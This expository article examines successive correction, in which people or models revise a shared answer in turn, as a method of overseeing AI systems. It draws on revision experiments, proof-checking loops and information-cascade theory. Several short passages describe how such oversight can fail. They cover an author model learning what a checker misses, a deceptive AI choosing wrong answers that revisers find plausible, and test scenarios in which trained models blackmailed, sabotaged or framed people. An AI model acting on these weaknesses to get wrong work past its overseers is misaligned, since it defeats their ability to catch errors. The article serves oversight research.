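# Successive correction of a shared estimate as a way to oversee AI systems

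## What successive correction is and how to tell whether it works

In successive correction, people or AI models work on an answer one after another. Each participant sees the current version and either keeps it or changes it, and the next participant starts from there. People write Wikipedia articles this way, and volunteers use the same process to position landmarks on OpenStreetMap, a map of the world. *Minimizing social bias with sequential collaboration* adds two workplace examples: a marketing team setting the price of a new product, and a team estimating how long a software project will take. AI researchers use the process to improve what models write. It might also help people check AI work that no overseer could check alone.

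### The procedure and its alternatives

Suppose several people take turns estimating the height of the Eiffel Tower. The first writes 200 metres. The second thinks that is too low and changes it to 320. The third finds 320 plausible and keeps it. The shared estimate is the single current answer, which each participant sees and may change. Everyone after the first person is a reviser, and a series of revisers, each starting from the answer the previous person left, is a chain. A stopping rule decides when the shared estimate becomes the final answer.

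*Modeling dependent group judgments* (Mayer and Heck, 2025) describes experiments in which people worked in chains of four or six to answer general-knowledge questions or place European cities on a map. Each person saw only the latest judgment and did not know their own position in the chain, so someone revising "320 metres" could not tell whether five people had confirmed the figure or one person had guessed it.

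Stopping rules vary more than the rest of the procedure. Experimenters usually fix the number of revisers in advance, while a Wikipedia article has no final reviser. In AI work, a common rule is to stop once a checking model finds nothing wrong. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) points out that under this rule, a checker that is reliable on isolated answers can let false ones accumulate when the same author keeps resubmitting. If a checker passes one wrong proof in ten, an author who submits ten different wrong proofs has about a 65% chance of getting at least one accepted. The chance is higher if the author learns from the rejections what the checker tends to overlook.

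In independent aggregation, an organiser collects answers from people or models who have not seen each other's, then averages the numbers or counts the votes. Because there is no shared estimate, participants cannot copy or correct each other's mistakes.

In other schemes, everyone revises at once. In *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring* (2026), several language models answer a multiple-choice question alone, exchange their reasoning, and then each reconsider. Each model still has its own answer after the exchange, so a dissenting answer can remain visible, whereas in a chain it disappears as soon as someone overwrites it.

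Debate is even less like successive correction. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and neither can alter the other's answer. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, decides which answer to accept. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains that in consultancy, a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it.

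### Scalable oversight and the uses of revision in AI

Debate and consultancy are studied in research on scalable oversight, meaning methods for a weaker judge to supervise a more capable AI system. The term used to have a more modest meaning. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites a 2016 definition by Dario Amodei and colleagues, who described the problem as making a limited amount of human oversight sufficient for training. By 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues were writing about supervising systems that might outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. *Confirmation bias* (2025) and most current research use this later meaning.

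Successive correction is a natural candidate for overseeing AI systems because a reviser has less to do than an author. Someone who could not have written a long proof or program may still spot one bad step in it, and the next reviser may spot another. Whether these small corrections add up has to be tested. *Comprehension Audits* finds no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production, although revision is routinely used to improve AI output.

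The best-known use of successive correction in AI safety is a training method from the company Anthropic. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted AI systems to help supervise other AI systems, with human input reduced to a short list of principles. They took a model trained only to be helpful and gave it about 183,000 prompts designed to draw out harmful replies, which it often produced. They then had the model criticise its own reply under one of 16 principles and rewrite the reply in light of the criticism. They did this four times per prompt, drawing a principle at random each time, and trained a new model on the rewritten replies.

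The first rewrite almost always removed most of the harm, and later ones sometimes helped a little more. Harmlessness scores rose with every revision while helpfulness scores fell, so whether the fourth version was better than the first depended on which score was used. Both scores came from models trained on human preferences, and Bai and colleagues warn that these become less reliable at high values. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewrites were generally less harmful anyway. In large models, skipping the criticism step made hardly any difference, so the improvement seems to have come mostly from the instruction to rewrite.

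Anthropic still uses revision. In January 2026 it replaced its list of standalone principles with a constitution that explains the reasons behind them, and its Claude models now use that document to write and rank training examples. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes one pipeline. Claude drafts a request for advice on an ethical dilemma, improves the draft and answers it. It then rereads the whole exchange alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrites the answer. Without that final rewrite, the model trained on the results misbehaved in 19% of test scenarios that offered it a chance to blackmail, sabotage or frame someone. With the rewrite, the rate was about 1%. However, in this pipeline a model revises the work of a model like itself, which is quite different from a weak judge supervising a strong system.

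*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a loop with a stricter stopping rule. A model writes a proof, checks it step by step, lists the errors and gaps, and uses the list to correct the proof. The loop accepts a proof only if it passes five separate checks. With each of three leading models of the time, it solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. If a checker missed one wrong proof in ten and its misses were independent, requiring five passes would reduce the share of wrong proofs accepted to one in a hundred thousand. But if it overlooked the same flaw every time, the extra checks would not help catch it.

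Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes Rethlas, a later open-source system that applies the same design to research mathematics. The author model keeps earlier rounds in memory, but each draft goes to a fresh referee that sees only the proof and its references. The loop ends when a referee reports no critical errors or gaps. On one question about algebraic groups, GPT-5.5 Pro working alone gave a wrong proof, while Rethlas, running GPT-5.5, proved the result in 44 minutes.

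Errors can remain even under a zero-error rule. That proof cited a survey theorem whose statement did not contain the assertion the argument needed. Liu also reports that Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra reviewed a number theory paper for twelve rounds without finding an error, and that a specialised checker from Liu's group then found one. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) sets out the original design, in which a proof that satisfies the referee goes to a second system that translates it into the language Lean. A computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, so this final check does not depend on the chain's judgment.

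### A model for numbers

Some simple algebra shows what a chain can and cannot do. Suppose the shared estimate is a number, and each reviser moves it part of the way towards their own judgment:

new = old + w × (own judgment − old)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. A reviser with w = 0 keeps the shared estimate, and one with w = 1 replaces it with their own judgment. Suppose also that the revisers' own judgments are independent and centred on the truth, with variance v.

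Each revision multiplies any error remaining from the first answer by (1 − w), but it also adds noise from the reviser's own judgment. It multiplies the existing variance of the shared estimate by (1 − w)² and adds w²v. These effects balance when the variance reaches vw/(2 − w), and further revisions do not change it.

| Weight w | What remains of an initial error of 100 after five revisers | Long-run variance | Independent judgments whose average is as precise |
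|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 77 | 0.026v | 39 |
| 0.3 | 17 | 0.18v | just under 6 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.33v | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | v | 1 |

No row is good in every column. Revisers who defer heavily to the shared estimate eventually reach a precise number, but they take 45 steps to cut an initial error to less than a tenth of its size. Revisers with w = 0.3 do that in seven steps, but their estimate then stops improving, and a thousand of them do no better than the average of six people's answers.

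Successive correction does not reduce a bias that all the revisers share. If everyone tends to guess 20 too high, each reviser pulls the shared estimate towards a number that is 20 too high, and the estimate settles there. Averaging independent judgments does not remove such a bias either. This bias is the simplest case of a shared error, a mistake that several revisers make for the same reason and so do not catch in each other's work.

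For a chain to match the plain average exactly, the second person must give their own judgment a weight of 1/2, the third 1/3, the fourth 1/4, and so on. The shared estimate is then always the average of all the judgments so far. Revisers need to know their place in the chain to do this, and the participants in Mayer and Heck's experiments did not.

Real revisers differ from the model in ways that can help or hinder correction. One is anchoring, in which seeing a number pulls a person's later judgment towards it, so a reviser's "own judgment" is partly shaped by the shared estimate. Suppose a reviser intends to give their own judgment a weight of 0.3, but seeing the shared estimate has already moved that judgment halfway towards it. The effective weight is then 0.15, and an initial error of 100 is still 44 after five revisers, instead of the 17 expected from the table.

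But in the more detailed model that Mayer and Heck propose, a reviser is more likely to change a number the further it lies from what they find plausible. Experts have a narrower range of plausible values and are less influenced by the anchor. People who know little can leave a good answer alone, so the chain gives extra weight to those who know more, which a plain average cannot do. Shared bias remains a problem in this model. When Mayer and Heck simulated a population whose judgments centred on the wrong value, chains were less accurate than averages.

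### A model for right-or-wrong answers

Many questions have no "part of the way". A proof is valid or it is not. Here two rates matter. A beneficial revision changes a wrong answer to the correct one, and b is the chance that a reviser makes one when the shared estimate is wrong. A harmful revision changes the correct answer to a wrong one, and h is the chance of that when the shared estimate is right. After each step,

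new accuracy = old accuracy × (1 − h) + (1 − old accuracy) × b

The accuracy tends to b/(b + h) from any starting point, and each step multiplies the distance from that limit by (1 − b − h). *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same result for a language model that repeatedly corrects itself. *MarkovScale* (2026) treats the process as a two-state Markov chain, in which the chance that the next answer is right depends only on whether the current one is.

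If each reviser in a chain corrects 10% of wrong answers and spoils 2% of right ones, accuracy that starts at 60% rises to about 71% after five steps and tends towards 83%. If accuracy starts at 95%, the same revisers lower it to about 89% after five steps, and it tends towards the same 83%. Accuracy falls in the second case because right answers outnumber wrong ones nineteen to one at the start, while the revisers are only five times as likely to fix a given wrong answer as to spoil a given right one.

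Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, states this as a break-even condition, in which a round of revision helps only if b exceeds h times the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. That ratio is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, makes the same point about strong reasoning models, which start with few errors to repair. This result is awkward for oversight because the systems that most need checking will often be right most of the time.

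Yang and colleagues found that the formula tracked real accuracy closely over five rounds, for eight models on eight datasets, though they add that the real process may be much more complex. The main simplification is that b and h stay constant, when in fact questions differ and the easy errors get fixed first. For example, assume that 40 of 100 answers are wrong and that revisers never spoil a correct one. If they have a 20% chance at each step of fixing each of 20 wrong answers and no chance of fixing the other 20, the average repair rate starts at 10%. That rate would eventually take accuracy to 100% if it held, but by the sixth step it has dropped to about 5%, and accuracy can never pass 80%.

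The rates b and h depend on the task, the instruction and the pairing of models, so they are not fixed properties of a single model. Reitich had one language model solve problems with another model's worked solution in view, then swapped their roles. Both rates changed on the same set of problems. Measuring the rates also requires a record of each answer before and after revision, because the total number of correct answers stays the same if revision introduces as many mistakes as it repairs.

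Neither model accounts for long documents, which can contain several errors at once and in which a reviser can fix one error while adding another. In both models, nobody cares what the final answer is. But real revisers may be lazy, eager to agree or keen on a particular result, and an AI system under supervision may be trying to get them to accept a wrong answer.

### Three tests of success

People who say that successive correction works may mean quite different things by it.

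The easiest claim to establish is that the chain beats its first answer. Bai and colleagues showed this for harmlessness, and the revisers in the worked example raise accuracy from 60% to 71%. But almost any extra effort will improve on one person's first attempt, so an organiser can't tell from this result whether the same effort would have helped more if used another way.

A harder question is whether the chain beats independent aggregation at equal cost. In the model for numbers, with w = 0.3, a chain of six people has a variance of 0.20v, against 0.17v for the average of six independent judgments. At twenty people the gap is wide: 0.18v against 0.05v. Right-or-wrong answers show a similar pattern. Seven people who answer a two-option question alone, each with a 60% chance of being right, also reach 71% by majority vote. Twenty-five of them reach about 85%, which is above the chain's ceiling.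 (This assumes that their errors are independent. If they are not, voting has a ceiling of its own.)

Small chains of real people have done better than the constant-weight model predicts. Mayer and Heck found that chains of six people placed cities more accurately than the average of six independent placements. With twenty people the difference was no longer statistically significant.

With AI models, it is hard to compare successive correction with independent attempts at equal computation. Huang and Yang solved five of six problems with their loop, compared with scores of 21% to 38% when the same models each picked the best of 32 independent attempts. But their loop calls the model many times per attempt and they ran it repeatedly, so part of the gain may come from extra computation. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) does match computation, and reports that sequential refinement beat parallel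 answering in 95.6% of the configurations it covers. However, its method takes a vote over the successive versions, so it is partly a form of aggregation.

The remaining question is whether the chain's final answer still depends on its first. We can test this by starting several chains from different answers and checking whether they end in the same place. Yang and colleagues manipulated the initial accuracy and found that the final accuracies converged. Convergence can be slow, though. With b = 0.10 and h = 0.02, a chain that starts at 20% accuracy reaches about 50% after five steps, while one that starts at 60% reaches 71%, so about half of the original gap remains. This test is especially important for oversight because the first answer will often come from the system being supervised, and a chain that never escapes its starting point lets that system determine the final answer.

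A chain can pass one of these tests and fail another. Revisers with w = 1 discard the first answer completely, but the result is only as good as the last person's opinion. Revisers with w = 0.05 improve on a badly wrong first answer, but after five steps the estimate still consists mostly of that answer.

Researchers disagree about which of these outcomes to expect. Some expect revision to remove errors, because people and models mainly change what they can see is wrong and leave the rest alone. Others expect early errors to persist through anchoring, herding (moving towards others' choices, for whatever reason) or an information cascade, in which each person reasonably copies earlier choices, so private evidence stops entering the record. Still others think the outcome depends on what revisers stand to gain, and that a chain corrects itself only if somebody has an incentive to disagree.

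## The case that successive revision removes errors

The optimistic view is that people mostly change what they can see is wrong, so most revisions improve the shared estimate. The psychologists Maren Mayer and Daniel Heck named this process sequential collaboration and ran the first systematic tests of it.

### Chains against averages

*Expertise-Weighing of Judgments in Wisdom of Crowds* (Mayer, 2022) reports three online experiments conducted in Germany. In two of them, participants answered 65 hard general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower or the year of Leonardo da Vinci's birth. In the other, they placed 57 European cities on maps that showed only land, sea and borders. Some participants worked in chains, where the first person answered alone and each reviser saw only the latest answer. Other participants answered alone, and the researchers averaged their answers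 in groups as large as the chains.

| Task | People | Chain length | Error of chain's last answer | Error of independent mean | Error of independent median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, students | 303 | 4 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Questions, adults of all ages | 646 | 6 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Cities, adults of all ages | 333 | 4 | about 100 km | about 116 km | about 104 km |

(Errors on the questions are in standard deviations of the independent answers.)

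Answers became more accurate along the chain in all three experiments. The fitted trends imply that the typical error fell from the first person to the last by about a sixth among the students and by about a third in the other two samples. Changes also generally became rarer and smaller, although each of these two trends fell short of statistical significance in one experiment.

The comparison with averaging is closer, and across the three experiments the chains did roughly as well as the average. Among the students there was no significant difference (p = 0.22). The six-person chains beat the average reliably but only slightly, by 0.014 standard deviations (p = 0.003). On the maps, the chains' final answers were 16 km closer to the truth than the average (p = 0.044). Most of that advantage disappears if the organiser takes the median of the independent placements instead of the mean, and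 the median beats the chain on squared error, which penalises large misses more heavily. Extreme answers can easily distort a mean. One participant put the Moon 120 quadrillion kilometres away, and although the researchers dropped the most extreme 1% of answers, one of the remaining extreme answers could still distort the mean of a group of four.

That is still a respectable result, because the chains used much less input. Revisers changed only about 20% of the answers to the general-knowledge questions. At that rate, about half of four-person chains end with the first person's guess unchanged, and the average chain contains fewer than two distinct contributions. The participants also had no financial reason to disagree with anyone, because their pay, about a euro or less, depended on time spent.

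Miller and Steyvers (2011) had earlier found a stronger result on ordering tasks. Participants tried to put items in the right order, starting from either the previous person's order or a random one, and could leave it unchanged. Mayer reports that the last order in a chain was more accurate than one made by pooling independent answers. Some of these chains were much longer, with up to 65 people, though Mayer and Heck note that there were only a few of them.

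Chains may suit ordering lists and placing cities on a map because a reviser can contribute partial knowledge. Someone who knows only that Berlin is near the Polish border can move it east without changing its north-south position. Averaging involves no such judgment and can place a coastal city in the sea.

### Weighting by opting out

A chain can give extra weight to people who know more without anyone having to measure their knowledge, because those who know little can leave the shared estimate unchanged.

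Suppose a quarter of the revisers are experts, who change the answer 80% of the time, while everyone else changes it 20% of the time. The final answer of a long chain is whatever the last person to make a change wrote. The probability that this person is an expert is

(0.25 × 0.8) / (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2) = 57%.

So the experts determine 57% of final answers, though they make up only 25% of the group. If novices edited as often as experts, the figure would drop to 25%. If novices changed 80% of answers and experts 20%, it would drop to 8%, and the chain would make less use of the experts' knowledge than a plain average would.

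Mayer, Broß and Heck (2023), in *Expertise determines frequency and accuracy of contributions in sequential collaboration*, tested this explanation in three experiments. They began by having 281 people place 17 cities on a map alone, to measure their knowledge. The same people then saw 40 more cities that they believed earlier participants had placed. In fact, the researchers had placed each city either in the right spot or at one of three fixed distances from it. People changed a placement more often when it was further off. Each standard deviation of extra knowledge nearly doubled the odds of a change and increased the average improvement from a change by about 34 km.

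People who know more might also differ in other ways, such as being more diligent, so the next experiment used training to create expertise. Participants estimated how many dots, between 100 and 599, were scattered over an image. Half of them learned to imagine a three-by-three grid, count the dots in one typical box and multiply by nine. The others read an essay on the importance of accurate judgments. Among 119 students, the training cut the average error from 36% to 20%. The trained students changed planted estimates more often and improved them more.

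In both experiments, experts changed correct answers more often than novices did, although the researchers had expected experts to recognise correct answers and leave them alone. Participants did not know that many of the planted answers were exactly right, so they may have assumed that they were supposed to find mistakes. The grid method also gives only an approximate count, so a trained person using it could replace a correct number with a slightly wrong one in good faith.

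The last experiment put 457 trained and untrained people into chains of two, in every possible order. Here trained people did leave correct answers alone more often than untrained people did. They also changed answers from untrained people more often than answers from other trained people, while untrained people changed both about equally often. Untrained people changed badly wrong estimates more often than accurate ones, but the difference was smaller than for trained people. When untrained people changed a trained person's estimate, they tended to make it worse.

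Final estimates were most accurate when both people had training and least accurate when neither did. Mixed pairs did better when the expert went second, because the expert could then fix the novice's mistakes, while a novice who went second could spoil the expert's good answer. This matters for scalable oversight, where the weaker party usually has the final say. A weak judge who can only accept or reject an answer at least cannot make it worse by editing it.

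These experiments don't show how much of the benefit comes from seeing an earlier answer and how much from being allowed to skip questions. Mayer tried to separate the two by also letting people who worked alone skip questions, but they rarely did. According to *Minimizing social bias with sequential collaboration*, a later study found that both contribute.

### A model of the individual reviser

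The 2025 model by Mayer and Heck turns this explanation into equations. Each person's range of plausible values is centred on the truth, and it is wider for harder questions and narrower for experts. The chance that a person changes the shared estimate is

G + (1 − G) × 4 × [Φ(d / DE) − ½]²

where d is the distance of the shared estimate from the truth, D is the difficulty of the question, and E is a number between 0 and 1 that is lower for experts. G is the person's general habit of changing things, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A person who decides to make a change draws a new answer from a narrower range, centred at a distance of E × d from the truth. This shift towards the old answer represents anchoring.

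Suppose the shared estimate for a tower's height is 60 metres too high, D is 100 metres, and nobody changes answers out of habit. An expert with E = 0.3 has a 91% chance of changing the estimate, and the new answer will be 18 metres too high on average. A novice with E = 0.9 has a 25% chance of changing it, and the new answer will be 54 metres too high on average.

In simulations, the model reproduced the earlier findings, including the surprising one that experts often change answers that are already good. In the model, they do this because an expert's plausible range is so narrow that even a small error stands out. But the researchers already knew these findings when they built the model, so the match is only weak evidence that the model is right.

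In a better test, they registered in advance a prediction that chains would lose their advantage over averaging as groups grew. With 27 chains of twenty people placing cities, the chains' lead shrank from about 26 km after six people to about 14 km after twenty, when it was no longer statistically significant. The prediction held, but averaging had still not overtaken the chains, although Mayer had earlier expected it to do so at around 12 to 15 people.

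Long chains also failed to settle. In Mayer's early results from chains of twenty, people near the end changed the answer about as often as people near the start, and a typical change still moved the city by more than 100 km. An organiser who waited for the changes to stop could therefore wait a very long time. Accuracy stopped improving after about ten people. From then on, harmful revisions cancelled out beneficial ones, roughly as expected from the constant-weight model of a chain.

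In the model, a chain's advantage over averaging depends on revisers differing in expertise. If everyone is equally skilled, the people who opt out know as much as those who step in, so giving more weight to those who step in achieves nothing. This is a concern when every reviser is a copy of the same AI model.

### Does it matter who gave the previous answer?

Participants in all these experiments knew nothing about the person who had given the previous answer. In practice, revisers often do know something, and they might defer to an expert's mistake or overwrite a good answer from someone they take less seriously. *Minimizing social bias with sequential collaboration* covers five experiments on this question. In three of them, an icon next to the shared estimate showed whether the previous person had received training (85 participants), was a man or a woman (186), or shared the participant's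 preference for Klee or Kandinsky (302). None of these labels significantly affected how often people changed the answer or by how much.

The evidence is stronger for some labels than for others. The experiment on training had only 85 participants and could not rule out a large effect. The data from the experiment on painters are compatible with only a small change in the odds of an edit, but a stranger's taste in art probably matters little to someone trying to locate Glasgow.

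The fourth experiment (538 participants) therefore gave each previous contributor a short biography. These characters included a professor of European geography and a bricklayer, and the researchers gave the knowledgeable ones more accurate answers. The previous person's expertise still had no detectable effect. A fifth experiment (878 participants) did find effects, but they were smaller than the minimum the researchers had set for an effect to matter.

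This mostly supports the optimistic view, since revisers seem to judge the answer more than its source. But it also means they made little use of a label that could have helped them. Knowing how often others had already kept an answer does seem to matter, since the same paper cites a study in which people behaved differently when they had this information.

### The exponential argument

Repeated checking also has mathematical support. If each check catches some fraction of the remaining errors, a modest number of checks should leave almost none. Watts and Sokol proved a version of this in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (2026). In their system, a language model writes an answer, and several checkers, each a separate run of a model, vote on it without seeing each other's verdicts. If enough approve, the system accepts the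 answer. Otherwise it discards the answer and the first model writes a new one.

On one maths problem, Watts and Sokol found that a checker approved a correct answer 73% of the time and a wrong one 21% of the time. Suppose a system has these approval rates and accepts an answer when at least half its checkers approve it. With more checkers, the share who approve an answer gets closer to its true approval rate, so correct answers pass almost every time and wrong ones become less and less likely to pass. With n checkers, a wrong answer's chance of passing is at most e^(−0.21n), so every eleven extra checkers divide this limit by ten. The cost per accepted answer rises in proportion to n, so the failure rate falls exponentially as spending rises.

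The two tests were small and used old models. Six checkers reviewed each answer, and four had to approve it. In the first test, GPT-4o-mini solved a maths problem and then faced a user who insisted on a wrong answer. Without checkers, it ended up giving a wrong answer 62% of the time. With them, 15.6% of the accepted answers were wrong, at 6.6 times the cost. In the second test, a customer-service bot running on GPT-3.5 leaked a password in 22% of replies without checkers and 3.2% with them. Watts and Sokol extrapolate that reaching a failure rate of one in a trillion would cost 109 times as much as an unchecked answer on the first task and 160 times on the second.

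Those extrapolations are hard to believe. They rest on samples of 50 to 100 answers, which can't reveal a rare wrong answer that checkers find convincing. Even a one-in-a-million mistake of that kind would put a failure rate of one in a trillion out of reach. The argument depends on several assumptions:

- The answer that checkers approve most often is a safe one. If some wrong answer wins more approval than every correct one, adding checkers will not remove it, and a strict threshold will favour it. Watts and Sokol accept that nobody can fully guarantee this condition when the number of possible answers is enormous.
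- Checkers vote independently on each answer. If they could see earlier verdicts and followed them, ten approvals might contain little more information than one.
- Each new draft is independent of earlier rejections. An author who learns what the checkers overlook breaks this assumption.
- The approval rates stay the same in use. The password test used a single attack, and a different one might fool the checkers more often.

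The system is also quite unlike a chain of revisers, because its checkers can reject a good answer but cannot change it. A reviser can turn a right answer into a wrong one. If each reviser repaired 30% of wrong answers and never spoiled a right one, ten revisers would leave only 3% of the original errors, and the decline would be exponential. If each also spoiled 2% of right answers, the share of wrong answers would level off at about 6%, however many revisers there were. The exponential argument therefore supports independent votes on a fixed answer much better than it supports successive correction.

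### What the mechanism needs

Weighting by opting out works best on tasks where people who can't produce the right answer can still recognise it, which psychologists call demonstrable tasks. Locating a city and counting the dots in an image each have one correct answer. Mayer and colleagues note that much of the work on Wikipedia is less clear-cut, because editors have to decide what to include and how to present it. AI oversight involves both kinds of task. A reviser may be able to see that a line of a proof does not follow, but may not be able to tell a flawed research plan from a good one.

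Successive revision also depends on revisers recognising their own limits. The 80% and 20% editing rates in the example above, which give experts most of the influence, assume that novices do this. Mayer lists the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill sometimes overrate themselves, as a threat to the process, though in the dot experiments untrained participants were not much keener to edit than trained ones. Results from German volunteers can't settle whether language models leave an answer alone when they should.

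Nobody in these experiments was trying to deceive anyone. The researchers planted errors of fixed distances or percentages, chosen without regard to what a reviser would miss. A deceptive AI system would choose a wrong answer that its revisers found plausible. In the model by Mayer and Heck, a reviser with no habit of making changes has only a 15% chance of changing an answer that is half a standard deviation from the truth, measured on that reviser's own plausible range. Such an answer would pass through five such revisers unchanged about 45% of the time.

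## The case that early errors take hold

Participants in Mayer and Heck's experiments did not know how many people had already accepted the answer they were shown. In other settings people often do know, since Wikipedia articles have an edit history and a second referee may hear what the first one decided. In 1992, two independent economics papers showed that such knowledge can lead sensible people to repeat a mistake indefinitely, even if nobody is lazy, timid or biased.

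Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, imagines 100 people choosing in turn between two neighbouring restaurants. Restaurant A starts with a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person also has an equally reliable private tip, and 99 of the tips favour B. But the one person whose tip favours A chooses first, and goes to A. The second person infers what the first person's tip was, and it cancels out her own. That leaves only A's slight initial advantage, so she goes to A too. She would have gone there whatever her tip, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. All 100 people end up at A, although their combined evidence overwhelmingly favours B.

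Banerjee calls the harm a "herd externality". The second person loses nothing by copying, as far as she can tell. But if she had followed her own tip, the third person would have gone to B, and so would everyone else.

### A worked example

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) gave this process its usual name, a cascade, in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. They define a cascade as a situation in which a person's best choice no longer depends on their own information.

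Their simplest model has two possible answers, equally likely at the start. Suppose each person has a private piece of evidence that points to the correct answer 70% of the time. People answer in turn. They see all the earlier answers but not the evidence behind them, and they give whichever answer seems more probable. Anyone undecided tosses a coin.

The first person follows their own evidence. The second gives the same answer if their own evidence supports it. If it doesn't, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and the second person tosses a coin.

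| Evidence of the first two people | Probability | Leads to a correct cascade | Leads to a wrong cascade | No cascade yet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| First right, second wrong | 0.21 | 0.105 | 0 | 0.105 |
| First wrong, second right | 0.21 | 0 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Both wrong | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 0.595 | 0.195 | 0.21 |

If the first two answers differ, the evidence behind them cancels out, and the third person is in the same position as the first. The chance that no cascade has begun falls to about 4% after four people and 0.04% after ten. About 25% of all sequences (0.195/0.79) eventually settle on the wrong answer.

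Answers can stop reflecting private evidence from the third person onward. Suppose the first two people both said A. The first person's evidence must have favoured A, which makes the odds for A 7 to 3, or 2.33 to 1. The second answer is weaker evidence because it may have come from a coin toss. The second person would say A 85% of the time if A is correct and 65% of the time if it is not, so this answer raises the odds only to 3.05 to 1. If the third person's own evidence points to B, the odds drop to 1.31 to 1, which still favours A. The third person therefore says A whatever their own evidence, and the fourth learns nothing from that answer. A hundred unanimous answers would then contain no more evidence than the first two, and someone who understood the process would give A a 75% chance of being right.

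A person answering alone is wrong 30% of the time, so even a very long sequence lowers the error rate by only about five percentage points. If people vote independently instead, the majority is wrong 22% of the time with three voters, 1.7% with 25, and about 0.001% with 101. A majority vote among three people who can't see each other's answers is therefore more reliable than a thousand people answering in turn. In a later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) calculate that people in this model realise less than half of the possible gain from learning from each other, however good their private evidence is.

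If undecided people always followed their own evidence instead of tossing a coin, fewer sequences would end in a wrong cascade, only about 16%. According to the review, overconfidence can help in the same way, because later people can infer more about an overconfident person's evidence from their answer.

### Experts who go first

Better information at the start can make the outcome worse. Suppose the first person's evidence is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%. If the second person knows this, they will copy the first even when their own evidence disagrees, and so will everyone after them. The whole sequence is then right 71% of the time, when equally informed people would have reached 75%. Bikhchandani and colleagues conclude that it may be better for the best-informed people to go last. Their later review gives the examples of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel,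 whose judges voted from least to most senior, and some US Navy courts, which still do something similar. In the dot-counting experiments, mixed pairs also did better when the trained person went second.

This is a problem for scalable oversight, where the stronger party usually writes the first draft. Suppose an AI system's answers are right 90% of the time, and each human reviser has independent evidence that is right 70% of the time. A reviser whose evidence contradicts the AI should still think the AI has a 79% chance of being right, and so should leave its answer alone. The error rate therefore stays at 10% however many revisers there are. Yet if the revisers could pool their evidence, three pieces of contrary evidence would outweigh the AI's answer.

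Cascades are also fragile because a long run of agreement rests on so little evidence. One new public fact can end a cascade, even if it is slightly weaker than a single person's private evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues report that when private evidence is right 75% of the time and there is no public evidence, 81% of cascades are correct. If about one public fact appears for every thousand people, 86% are correct by the thousandth person, and ten such facts raise this to 98%. In a chain that revises a computer program, the public fact could be a test result that every reviser can see.

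### When revisers see only the latest answer

The cascade model assumes that people can see earlier answers. According to Bikhchandani and colleagues, a running tally of those answers would have the same effect, and cascades can form even when people see only the last few answers. But in Mayer and Heck's experiments, people in the chains saw only the latest answer.

For a question with two possible answers, this prevents a rational cascade but also any improvement. The first answer is right 70% of the time, and so is each reviser's evidence. If the two disagree, the reviser has no reason to prefer either. The new answer is again right 70% of the time, whether undecided revisers keep the old answer, replace it or toss a coin. The next reviser therefore faces the same choice, and accuracy stays at 70% however many people revise.

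Estimates in Mayer and Heck's chains improved, but their participants were not equally informed. They also answered with numbers or positions on a map, which can carry much more information than a choice between two options.

### Shared numbers

Cascade theory applies much less well when people report numbers. If the first person in the worked example says "70% likely to be A" and the second has contrary evidence, the second can say "50%", and the third can work out what both of them knew. Lee showed in 1993 that the range of available answers matters in this way, and Bikhchandani and colleagues explain the principle in their review. If each person's answer shifts at least slightly with their private evidence, later people can recover that evidence and no cascade forms. If people can choose only from a limited set of separate answers, wrong cascades can always arise.

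Giving people a few more options can make a group less accurate, as Bikhchandani and colleagues show with an example similar to this one. Suppose that people can answer "true", "false" or "unsure", and that they lose 1 point for a wrong answer and 0.25 for "unsure". Someone who is 70% confident expects to lose 0.3 points by choosing the answer they think is right, so they say "unsure". So does everyone after them, because nobody has revealed any evidence, and a group of any size ends up unsure. Without the "unsure" option, the group would have reached the right answer about three times in four.

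Rewards can also make people treat a continuous scale as a set of separate options. In Banerjee's formal model, people can choose any point on a line, but only one point earns a reward. Someone who slightly adjusts another person's choice loses the reward if that choice was right, so people either copy it exactly or ignore it. A question with one exact answer, such as a password, creates the same incentive.

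Revisers can lose information even without such rewards, because they first decide whether to change the number. In the general-knowledge experiments, they changed only about 20% of answers. If someone thinks a tower is 310 metres tall but leaves "320" in place, the next person can't tell whether the reviser agreed, had a slightly different number in mind or had no idea.

People may also misread the numbers they see. Eyster and Rabin argued in 2010 that even when answers reveal everyone's evidence, people can become confident and wrong if they overlook how much the earlier judgments copied one another. Suppose ten people with equally strong private evidence state their confidence in turn, and each treats every earlier statement as new evidence. The third person counts the first person's evidence twice, because the second person's statement already includes it. The fourth counts it four times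 and the tenth counts it 256 times, giving it as much weight as the other nine pieces of evidence combined.

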